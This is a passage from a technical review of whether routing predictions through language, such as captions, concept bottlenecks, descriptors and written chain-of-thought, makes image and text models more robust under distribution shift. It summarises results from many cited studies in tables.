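| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 |

Accuracy fell in all six models, though one of the drops was not statistically significant. The strongest model lost only 3 points, so the effect may be much smaller in current models. The faces were also chosen because they are hard to describe in words, so the result shows a worst case.

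The evidence on spatial layout is less clear. In a second task, Liu and colleagues asked models how much water to put in a cup so that it would reach the rim at the same tilt as another cup. Written reasoning made no significant difference, but accuracy on the four-way choice was only 31% to 42%, so it had little room to fall before reaching the 25% expected from guessing. *VisuLogic* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, gave text-only models GPT-4o's captions and noted that even GPT-4o had difficulty describing the details accurately.

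Fine texture raises a similar difficulty, although none of these studies isolates it. "Streaked breast" fits many birds whose streaks differ in width and spacing, and a photograph shows those differences. Leaving them out of the description might make the predictor more robust to image noise, which damages fine texture before it hides the bird's shape. But the predictor then couldn't distinguish species that differ only in their streaks.

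### Errors of seeing

Counts and directions are easy to put into words, but the describer has to get them right, and recent benchmarks suggest that current models most often fail at this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%.

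A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the perception share at 72%. The share partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them include an image and the researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed. But people who tried the candidate questions showed the opposite pattern, doing best on vision and worst on maths and language.

Extra reasoning did little to reduce the visual errors. Kelly and colleagues used a strict score that counts a task as solved only if the model answers four versions of it correctly, four times each. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. The model could in principle have rechecked the image while reasoning. A text-only predictor can't, so if a caption gives the wrong number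 of mugs, better reasoning won't recover the right one.

Two other benchmarks from late 2026 support this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. Errors in perception caused 53% of the failures, and errors in abstract reasoning caused only 5%. Most of the rest were wrong inferences about what the picture implies but does not show. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed the same 16% of its items in all three runs. The figure was 62% for counting and 37% for reading text in images.

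But the best models are improving. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the vision tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* by the strict measure. A model that good would describe images with far fewer mistakes than BLIP, the captioner used for most of the text-only results on ImageNet. Those vision tasks use unaltered images, though, so the score doesn't show whether the model's descriptions would stay correct after a shift.

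## Whether the bottleneck or the language training does the work

In a few tests, researchers have separated the bottleneck from the language training by giving two small models the same text and making only one predict through it. Other experiments, mostly on CLIP, vary the text and the photographs separately.

### Predicting from an inferred rule

*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) proposed L3, a method for learning a new task from a few examples by describing the task in words. In one test, the model receives four pictures of coloured shapes that all fit a hidden rule, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and must decide whether a fifth picture also fits the rule. A describer generates ten candidate rules from the four pictures. A predictor, trained to judge how well a picture fits a sentence, checks each candidate against the four pictures. L3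 keeps the best candidate and applies it to the fifth picture.

The description here is of a rule, not an input. The bottleneck lies between the examples and the answer, because everything the model learns from the four pictures has to fit into one sentence. The predictor still sees the fifth picture, so a misleading background there could affect the prediction.

A second test used text. The model was given five words altered by the same rule and had to apply that rule to a sixth. The training descriptions came from people who had tried to work out the rules, and L3 generated 100 candidate descriptions for each new problem.

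Andreas and colleagues compared L3 with a direct model that predicts from the averaged features of the examples. They also trained a version of the direct model that learned to write the descriptions as a side task but didn't use them to predict. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | Shapes, familiar rules (validation), % | Shapes, new rules (validation), % | Shapes, test, % | Word editing, test, % |
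|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 63 | 62 | 64 | 62 |
| Direct, with descriptions as a side task | 63 | 69 | 64 | 59 |
| L3 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 76 |
| L3, given the true description | 77 | 80 | 78 | – |

L3 did best on both tests, and Andreas and colleagues conclude that forcing decisions through language improves generalisation to new combinations of familiar concepts. The results for new rules bear most directly on that conclusion, but they are less clear. The side task alone raised accuracy there from 62% to 69%, and the bottleneck added another 3 points. With about 500 problems in that group, the additional gain could easily be due to chance.

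The word-editing result is stronger, but the gain came from searching over candidate rules. L3 scored 66% on the validation problems when it wrote only one rule, the same as the direct model, and 80% when it had 100 candidates to check against the examples. A model that uses language only in training has no written candidates to check, so this search is an advantage of predicting through words, but a different one from leaving out irrelevant detail.

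In a third test, an agent had to find treasure buried at a fixed distance and direction from some landmark, such as a heart, on maps that kept changing. L3 tried 100 written descriptions of the place and kept the one that earned the most reward. It learned new tasks much faster than an agent without descriptions. The test included no agent that learned the descriptions as a side task, so it can't show whether the faster learning came from the bottleneck or the language training.

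### Dropping the text at test time

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, suspected that L3's benefit came from training on language. Their alternative, language-shaped learning, averages the features of a class's example images and trains the network to minimise

classification loss − λ log p(description | average features),

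where λ sets how much the descriptions count. The second term falls when a small language model can write the class's description from the average, so the features have to represent whatever the description mentions. After training, the researchers discard the language model and classify new images from the features alone.

They compared L3, language-shaped learning and a model without language on the shapes task and on CUB. On CUB, each model trained on 100 bird species, then saw one photograph of each of five new species and had to sort more photographs among those five. L3 and language-shaped learning used the same kind of image network and the same descriptions.

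| Model | Shapes, % | New bird species, % |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| L3 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| Language-shaped learning | 67.3 | 61.2 |

The margins of error are about 1 point, so the two language methods are level on shapes, and the bottleneck added nothing to the training signal. On birds, the bottleneck hurt performance, and L3 scored below the model without language. Mu and colleagues found that L3 needed many more descriptions per species even to approach that model, whereas language-shaped learning gained little from more than 20.

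These results seem to contradict the earlier experiment, in which the side task didn't help on the shapes test. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to a flaw in the earlier control, which used one network for the example pictures and another for the picture to be judged. Only the first network learned to predict descriptions, and the second overfitted. Their own method uses one network for both. They did not repeat the word-editing test, where L3 had led the side-task model by 17 points, so that result still favours the bottleneck.

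The content of the descriptions mattered. Neither colour words alone nor descriptions without colour words gave the full benefit. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions between classes, language-shaped learning did no worse on birds than the model without language, but its accuracy on shapes fell.

L3's failure on birds also reflects its describer, a small network that learned from 20 descriptions per species. Some of its sentences were ungrammatical or gave the bird the wrong colour. A current language model would write much better ones, so the bird result is weak evidence against bottlenecks built on such models. The test also changed only the species, so its backgrounds would not have misled a network that had learned to use them. The medical experiments did include misleading cues, and KnoBo's bottleneck far outperformed language-shaped learning when the cue was the hospital.

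### Explanations that decide which feature counts

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested language as a training signal under distribution shift. Their agents moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In training, the right object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so any of the three features was enough to find it. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

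Agents trained on rewards alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest of the three features to learn. Other agents also had to predict written explanations during training that mentioned only one feature. In the test, these agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. The rewards were the same for every group and never favoured one feature over another, so the explanations caused the difference. The agents needed no explanations during the test, much as some robots train on written reasoning and then run without it.

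Not just any extra training material would have had the same effect. In the two-dimensional version of a related task, agents that had to reconstruct the image but received no explanations did poorly, although an image contains more information than a sentence. Irrelevant explanations did not help, and neither did giving the agent the relevant explanations as input without requiring it to predict them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict.

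This is good evidence that language can change how a model generalises without any bottleneck. The experiment did not include an agent that had to act on a description alone, so we can't tell from it which arrangement works better. The result also depended on someone knowing which feature to explain. Agents given colour explanations learned to use colour just as readily, and a bird classifier trained to cite the lake in its explanations would presumably learn to use the lake. The setting was also favourable because colours, shapes and textures recombined freely across the training rooms, so the agents could learn what "red" meant separately from "square".

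### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP, released in 2021, lost much less accuracy than earlier image classifiers on several shifted versions of ImageNet. It differed from them in several ways, including the size of its training set and its use of captions instead of class labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco and others, reports experiments that change these factors one at a time.

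The main experiment changed the supervision but kept the images the same. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, and the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on these captions using CLIP's method and another, with the same image network, on the ordinary class labels. At a given in-distribution accuracy, both models had roughly the same out-of-distribution accuracy, so the captions gave no extra effective robustness. Neither model came close to the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

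Training on captions also made the model less accurate. It reached 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the model trained on labels. When the researchers replaced the captions with a template containing only the class name, accuracy rose to 50.5%. One duck photograph had the tags "lake", "water" and "bird", which illustrates why captions might not discourage a network from learning backgrounds.

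A second experiment kept a more varied collection of images, 15 million photographs from YFCC, and removed most of the language. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for about 11% of the photographs, and trained an ordinary classifier on those. The result was close to a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions:

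| Training on YFCC | ImageNet, % | Average of shifted sets, % |
|---|---|---|
| Images with full captions (CLIP) | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then labels found in captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

In further tests, the researchers varied the wording of the prompts, sometimes adding random words, and tried training methods related to CLIP's on ImageNet images without text. Neither approach produced a useful gain in effective robustness. Some prompts appeared to increase it, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

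Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are varied. Language helps indirectly, because a developer can collect captioned photographs from the internet without paying anyone to label them. This evidence counts against both bottlenecks and language training as explanations for CLIP's robustness.

This conclusion is limited because the models in these experiments were much less accurate than the original CLIP, and because OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so nobody outside could retrain it on the same photographs without captions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), a later paper on the same subject, still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Shi and colleagues also found that such comparisons depend on the choice of in-distribution test set, which is another reason for caution, especially about the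 YFCC results.

### Random words in place of descriptors

Menon and Vondrick improved CLIP's accuracy by adding descriptors from GPT-3 to each class name, as in "a waffle, which has a round shape". In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the class names and the CLIP network but replaced the descriptors with random words, such as "foot loud", and random strings of characters. The table shows the average accuracy of this method, WaffleCLIP, on eight ordinary datasets, and its accuracy on three shifted versions of ImageNet.

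| Text for each class | Ordinary datasets, % | Artworks and other renditions, % | Sketches, % | Hard photographs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 57.3 | 66.0 | 40.7 | 29.6 |
| Class name and GPT-3 descriptors | 58.6 | 65.1 | 41.1 | 29.2 |
| Class name and random text | 58.6 | 67.3 | 42.0 | 31.5 |

Random text matched the descriptors on the ordinary datasets and beat them by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the three shifted ones. The descriptors lowered accuracy on two of those three. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Each added phrase slightly shifts the embedding of the class name, and the average over many phrases represents the class more reliably than any single one. Adding random noise directly to the embeddings did not help, so the variation has to come from the text.

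The descriptors' meaning still had some effect. When the researchers gave each class another class's complete list of descriptors, average accuracy fell from 58.6% to 55.0%. Adding a broad category such as "food" or "breed" to the prompt also raised the average for plain class names from 57.3% to 59.0%, partly because it clarified ambiguous names such as "boxer". But the category is the same for every class in a dataset, so it doesn't describe the image in any detail.

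Gare, Shi and colleagues ran the opposite test in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), keeping the descriptors and deleting the class names. ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. With class names alone it was 55.3%, so most of the accuracy had come from the names. GPT-3 wrote the descriptors without seeing any images, and they can be wrong after a shift. For example, GPT-3 described strawberries as red, but those in the sketch dataset are colourless line drawings.

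Gare and colleagues then used ImageNet training photographs to choose descriptors that fit each class. Choosing five per class from the same GPT-3 pool raised accuracy without names to 19.4% and improved it on all four shifted test sets. With a larger pool of attributes, no limit on the number per class and 16 labelled photographs per class, accuracy reached 45.5%.

Even this version was not more robust than class names. Its accuracy fell by 26.1 points between ImageNet and the sketches, from 45.5% to 19.4%. Accuracy with class names alone fell by 23.7 points, from 55.3% to 31.6%. Choosing descriptors on ImageNet can also fit them too closely to ImageNet. With the full GPT-3 pool, choosing them this way raised accuracy on ImageNet from 15.5% to 18.1% but lowered it on the sketches from 9.6% to 7.1%.

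Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) found a more favourable result for descriptors in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* They used each class name once and kept it out of the descriptors, so averaging over variations of the name could not help. For each photograph, CLIP picked the three most likely classes by name. The method then chose the five descriptors per class that best separated those three in a sample of training photographs. On the CUB birds, accuracy rose from 51.7% with names alone to 53.8%. It reached 52.3% when the same procedure chose from a random pool, so the descriptors' meaning seems to account for most of this gain. On ImageNet, the gain was only 0.7 points with descriptors and 0.3 with the random pool.

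Ma and colleagues also report 50.1% accuracy on ImageNet when the class name has no weight in the final score, compared with 11.7% for GPT-style descriptors without their selection. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the shortlist of three classes still came from the class names, and whenever it included the right class, a random guess would have been correct a third of the time. In their other comparisons, they also tuned the weight of the class name separately for each dataset. Well-chosen descriptors can evidently help distinguish similar classes, but they add little to what the names provide.

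### One photograph per class

LaBo, the CLIP-based bottleneck that Yang and colleagues introduced in *Language in a Bottle*, was on average 11.7 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe across 11 datasets when each class had one training photograph. The advantage disappeared as the number of photographs grew.

| Photographs per class | Linear probe, % | LaBo, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
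| 2 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 79.1 |
| All | 87.4 | 85.7 |

Both models used the same CLIP image network and the same photographs, but only LaBo used text. GPT-3 wrote up to 500 sentences about each class, and LaBo kept about 50 concepts per class from them. Before training, LaBo gave each concept a higher weight for the class GPT-3 had written it about. If GPT-3 wrote "black-and-white striped fur" about badgers, that phrase counted in favour of "badger" from the start. The probe had to learn to recognise badgers from one picture alone.

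The experiment shows that prior knowledge helps when examples are scarce, but not that the bottleneck helps. A fairer comparison would use a probe whose weights start from CLIP's embeddings of the class names. When Feng and colleagues tested their own description-based classifier, giving the probe this information removed most of its disadvantage. LaBo's decline relative to the probe fits this explanation, because knowledge from GPT-3 matters less once the photographs supply the same information.

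Other results suggest that LaBo's scores often don't measure what the words mean. The researchers asked people to check the concepts with the largest weights. On average, people found that a concept applied to only 24% of the photographs of its class, and to 14% of the ten photographs that CLIP had matched with it most closely. Some pictures had low resolution, which made the task harder. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists some of LaBo's concepts for birds, including two that don't describe the bird's appearance, "song is a trill" and "adds color and life to our forests".

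All 11 comparisons used test photographs of the same kind as the training photographs, so the 11.7 points are not a gain in robustness.

### Newer networks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the doubts about GPT-written descriptors. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared the descriptors with general word lists in bottlenecks built on four image networks, including more recent designs than CLIP's. The bottlenecks that used general lists were 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate in every comparison. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases as a baseline.

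The choice of text can still matter. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) selects descriptions by their estimated usefulness for training and reports better results than with other sets, including on a newer CLIP network trained on more data. According to the paper, if the gains came merely from having text, they would have been similar for all the sets.

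De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take the concepts from the image network itself. They train an ordinary classifier, extract recurring patterns from its internal features, and have GPT-4.1 name each pattern from example images. A bottleneck built from these concepts was more accurate than earlier ones that used the same number of concepts per prediction. The researchers limit that number because a predictor that combines hundreds of scores can exploit leakage, and they report that existing bottlenecks perform much worse than direct models under such limits. The names are added after the network has learned its features from images, so the concepts may include any spurious cues it has picked up.

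The finding that class names and averaging account for most of the benefit of descriptors has held up, although Gare and colleagues' 2026 test used one of the original CLIP networks from 2021. Models that can write an accurate paragraph about a photograph are a different case. The closest precedents are the experiments with L3 and language-shaped learning, which used small networks that learned to write from a few thousand descriptions. A comparable test today would train two copies of a current model on the same images and text, let only one see the image when it answers, and test both on images with changed backgrounds.

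## Written reasoning in language models under shift

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is only a partial bottleneck. Because the model still has access to the question when it answers, it can write sensible steps and then rely on a spurious cue. The steps could still help after a shift, either because learning to write them teaches the model better features or because they split an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts.

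Text tasks allow more controlled tests than photographs do, because researchers can hide part of the input, plant a cue of known strength, or check every written step with a program.

### Hiding part of the text

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested a strict bottleneck for text. The describer selects words or sentences from the input as a rationale, and the predictor receives only the rationale.

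At test time, the researchers added a misleading sentence that left the correct answer unchanged, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable review of a beer's appearance. The table compares an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text with two strict models, VIB and SPECTRA, which select their extracts by different methods. The figures are percentages correct, except for SQuAD, which uses F1 scores.

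| Task | Whole text, original | Whole text, attacked | VIB, original | VIB, attacked | SPECTRA, original | SPECTRA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| Questions on a passage (MultiRC) | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 89.7 |
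| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 | 94.5 | 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues count the strict models as more robust on four of the five tasks because their scores fell less under attack. But their scores after the attack are not consistently higher than the ordinary classifier's. VIB scores well above the classifier on beer reviews and 4.7 points above it on fact checking, but about the same on MultiRC and lower on SQuAD and hotel reviews. SPECTRA has a clear lead only on beer reviews.

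The describer caused the failure on hotel reviews. The task was to judge cleanliness, and when the added sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB included that adjective in its extract 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". An extract can also remove the context that shows a word is irrelevant. A predictor that receives "dirty" without "my car" will probably treat it as describing the room.

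The describers had also learned to rely on a sentence's position. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the misleading sentence came at the start of the passage, but only to 72.1 when it came at the end.

On MultiRC, training VIB on extracts chosen by people made its extracts more like the human ones on ordinary text, but VIB then selected the misleading sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) also found that training on human extracts did not protect models against attacks designed to change the selection.

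A more successful fix was to insert random Wikipedia sentences into the training passages and penalise the describer for selecting them. This raised the accuracy of VIB with human extracts on attacked FEVER passages from 81.4% to 86.1%. An ordinary classifier that learned to predict the same extracts as a side task, but still read the whole text, improved only from 77.1% to 78.7%. Both models had the same extra supervision, so this is some of the better evidence that teaching a model which text to ignore helps more when a strict bottleneck keeps the predictor from seeing that text.

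### Explanations in the model's own words

A model that writes free-text explanations still sees the whole input. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained models to give a label and then explain it. Because the explanation comes after the label, it can't influence the label at test time, so any effect on robustness must come from training.

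One of their tasks was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard training data contain accidental cues, such as the words "nobody" and "sleeping", which tend to appear in contradictions. The researchers collected a "hard" set of test items on which such cues point to the wrong label.

With 1,000 training examples, learning to explain raised the accuracy of BART-large, a language model with about 400 million parameters, from 73.8% to 75.9% on the hard items. When the researchers shuffled the explanations between examples, accuracy fell to 71.3%, so the content mattered. But with more training data, explanations often made models rely more on the cues, though results varied between model families.

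The kind of explanation also mattered. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy on hard items by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points.

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) had the model write its explanation before the label, and found much larger benefits. They planted cues by choosing 1,000 training examples so that, for instance, every offensive post was long and every inoffensive one was short. The other cues were the tense of the first verb, whether the first noun was plural, and which of two automatically formed groups of similar texts the input belonged to. The test data lacked these patterns. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with the planted-cue results averaged over the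 cues.

| Task | No cue, label only, % | No cue, explanation first, % | Planted cue, label only, % | Planted cue, explanation first, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence makes sense (ComVE) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Is the claim true (CREAK) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Is the post offensive (SBIC) | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

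Explanations raised accuracy by 10 points on CREAK and 13 on e-SNLI when the training data contained a cue. They did not completely remove the cue's influence. On e-SNLI, the correlation between the cue and the model's predictions fell from 0.494 to 0.179. Without a cue, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks.

Irrelevant explanations also helped a little. When Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between examples with the same label, the average gain on CREAK and e-SNLI was 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for the proper explanations. More than two thirds of the benefit therefore depended on the explanation fitting the input. They suggest that irrelevant explanations may help because the extra text distracts the model from the cue.

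The experiment did not include a model that learned from the same explanations but gave its answer first, so we can't tell whether the gain came from writing the explanation before the answer or just from learning to write it.

### Why the three studies disagree

The form of the cue explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues added a separate sentence, which a describer can leave out. Nobody can remove sentence length or tense from a text, but a person explaining why a post is offensive rarely mentions its length, so Ludan and colleagues' explanations directed the model toward other features. The cues that Ross and colleagues studied are harder to avoid because they are part of the meaning. A good explanation of why "the man is sleeping" contradicts "the man is running" has to mention sleeping.

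The planted cues were also unusually strong. In the main experiments, they predicted the label perfectly. In a test on e-SNLI, explanations helped only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8. A word like "nobody" is a weaker cue across a whole dataset because most examples don't contain it.

Ross and colleagues also found that, among models with 140 to 774 million parameters, the larger ones within a family generally benefited more from explanations. GPT-3 showed the same trend at a larger scale. With planted cues, explanations added 6.85 points on average for the version with 175 billion parameters but 1.78 for the smallest, with 2.7 billion. Without a cue, explanations lowered the smallest version's score by 13.2 points, probably because it wrote poor ones.

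The studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ludan and colleagues always used 1,000 training examples, and Ross and colleagues also often found a benefit with that little data. A model has more to learn from an explanation when it has few examples, because with 100,000 it can learn much of the same information from the labels.

### A test with strings of letters

These studies used models already trained on a great deal of text, so the researchers could not know which problems were new to the models. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small language models from scratch on artificial puzzles.

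Each puzzle is a string of letters followed by operations to apply in order. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. Given "APPL, rotate, shift", the model should write the intermediate string NCCY, note that "shift" remains, and answer CCYN. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of operations missing from the training data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the written step and the answer were exactly right.

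| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written step correct, % | Answer correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |

A model asked to rotate APPL twice would correctly write NCCY but then shift it instead of rotating it again. In the last two rows of the table, the model applied the operations in the order it had learned, regardless of the order requested. Its written steps were wrong, but its answers were right because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. When the researchers replaced rotation with reversing the string, the order affected the result, and both the steps and the answers were always wrong.

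Changes in length had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings never gave a correct answer for strings of two, three, five or six letters. The models tended to add or remove letters so that the steps matched the length they had learned. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also lowered accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes fragile even under moderate shifts. They support this with a bound on the error after a shift:

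test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n).

B is the largest possible loss on one example, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. If the test contains only combinations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The loss cannot exceed B, so the bound is then compatible with both complete failure and perfect generalisation. The same bound applies to models that write no steps.

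The experiments vary the training and test data but not whether the model writes steps, so they show that written steps can fail after a shift, but not that a model would do better without them.

### A spurious cue in the puzzles

The failure on rotate–rotate may occur because, in the three training combinations, "rotate" as the first operation is always followed by "shift". The rule "if the first operation was rotate, shift next" therefore fits every training example, just as "forest path means cuckoo" fits every training photograph in TravelingBirds. A matching rule fits the training examples for the shift–shift test, where "shift" as the first operation is always followed by "rotate".

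The model could use this rule only because its context still contained the original question when it wrote the answer. A separate predictor given only "NCCY, rotate" could not know what the first operation had been. It would have practised rotating strings on the second step of shift–rotate, so it should answer correctly if its training had covered that string. A strict bottleneck might therefore have prevented this failure, much as separate contexts protect the recursive language models described earlier. Zhao and colleagues did not test such a design.

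*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026) suggests that a model can appear to recombine operations in the puzzles when it has learned only the overall effect of a sequence. The paper calls two sequences of operations equivalent if they have the same overall effect, as rotate–shift and shift–rotate do. Accuracy on new combinations fell to near zero when none of the test combinations was equivalent to one in training.

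### Do the results carry over to large models?

In the best-known reply, the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to show how reasoning models behave. He also argues that the puzzles require computation, not reasoning, because they leave no room to consider several approaches or to notice a mistake and try again. He points out that people also reason badly outside their own fields, and that the paper never compares its models with people.

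The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two existing ones, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. Both fine-tuned models were perfect on familiar combinations. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA was right 8.52% of the time and Qwen 0.01%. Corrupting 5% of the symbols in the question lowered LLaMA's accuracy to 32.3% and Qwen's to 10.0%.

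However, fine-tuning on such narrow data may have created the problem. After training on two-step puzzles, both models failed on every one-step puzzle. Applying one operation is easier than applying two, so these failures are weak evidence about what the models could compute. The models had probably learned that every puzzle has two steps, which was true of all their training examples. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen data was enough for models to start solving a new combination.

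Goedecke's objection about trying again still holds, because the puzzles' format allows only one intermediate string before the answer, while current reasoning models can write thousands of words and often correct themselves. His comparison with people matters for whether to call the reasoning a "mirage", but not for whether written steps help after a shift.

A model of 14 billion parameters can learn a shortcut from narrow training data even if it writes out its steps, so the results carry over to large models in this one respect. They don't show how often this happens to models trained on varied reasoning problems.

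### Steps that extend to longer problems

More varied training data gave much better results in a similar experiment. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on strings of six symbols with five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, remove duplicates and rotate. They compared models that wrote every step with models that gave only the final answer. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total. Each five-step problem in the mixed set used at most two different operations.

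| Training problems | Answer format | 3 steps, % | 5 steps, % | 7 steps, % | 9 steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Written steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 1 step | Answer only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | Written steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 steps | Answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Written steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Answer only | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

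Models trained on three-step problems solved 79.3% of nine-step problems when they wrote out their steps and 5.1% when they gave only the answer. The answer-only model was also less accurate on three-step problems, so this comparison does not control for in-distribution accuracy. But its accuracy also fell more between three and nine steps, by 71 points compared with 20 for the model that wrote its steps.

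Written steps also helped with new combinations of operations. The researchers left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems, so it appeared in training only on its own. On nine-step problems, accuracy with written steps was still between 66.7% and 87.1%, depending on which operation was left out. For "reverse", accuracy was 87.1% with written steps and 5.5% without them.

This test is close to the one that Zhao and colleagues' models failed. Liang and colleagues used five operations in many combinations, included single-step examples and started from a pretrained model. With that much variety, a rule such as "after rotate comes shift" no longer fits the training data, so the model has to read which operation comes next. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these changes mattered most.

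### When the theory predicts success

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound that explains how short problems can prepare a model for longer ones. Let a problem have T steps, let the model write k tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, and let B be the largest possible loss on one token. If R₁ to R_T are the expected losses on the separate steps, then

loss on the final answer ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

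The idea is that the final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong. With nine steps, each wrong 1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 9% of the time. A model that has learned each step does not need an example of the whole problem. The sum of the steps' error rates usually grows with the number of steps, but the multiplier does not.

The model uses the same parameters for every step, so examples of one step can help with the others. With T steps and n training examples per step, the part of the bound due to limited data is proportional to √(T/n). Quadrupling the number of steps therefore doubles this part instead of quadrupling it.

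The guarantee requires the steps in the long problem to resemble those in training. If they don't, the bound gains a term for each step, which measures how much worse the model could do on the new version of that step. The experiment suggests that the steps did become harder in longer problems, perhaps because the strings and the lists of remaining operations were longer than any in training. A nine-step problem is like three three-step problems in a row, so if its steps were as easy as those in the short problems, the model with 99.3% accuracy on three steps would solve 0.993³, or about 98%, of the nine-step problems. It solved 79.3%.

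The written state must also contain everything needed for the next step. In the main experiment, each step listed the current string and the operations still to come. When the researchers left this record out, average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step ones.

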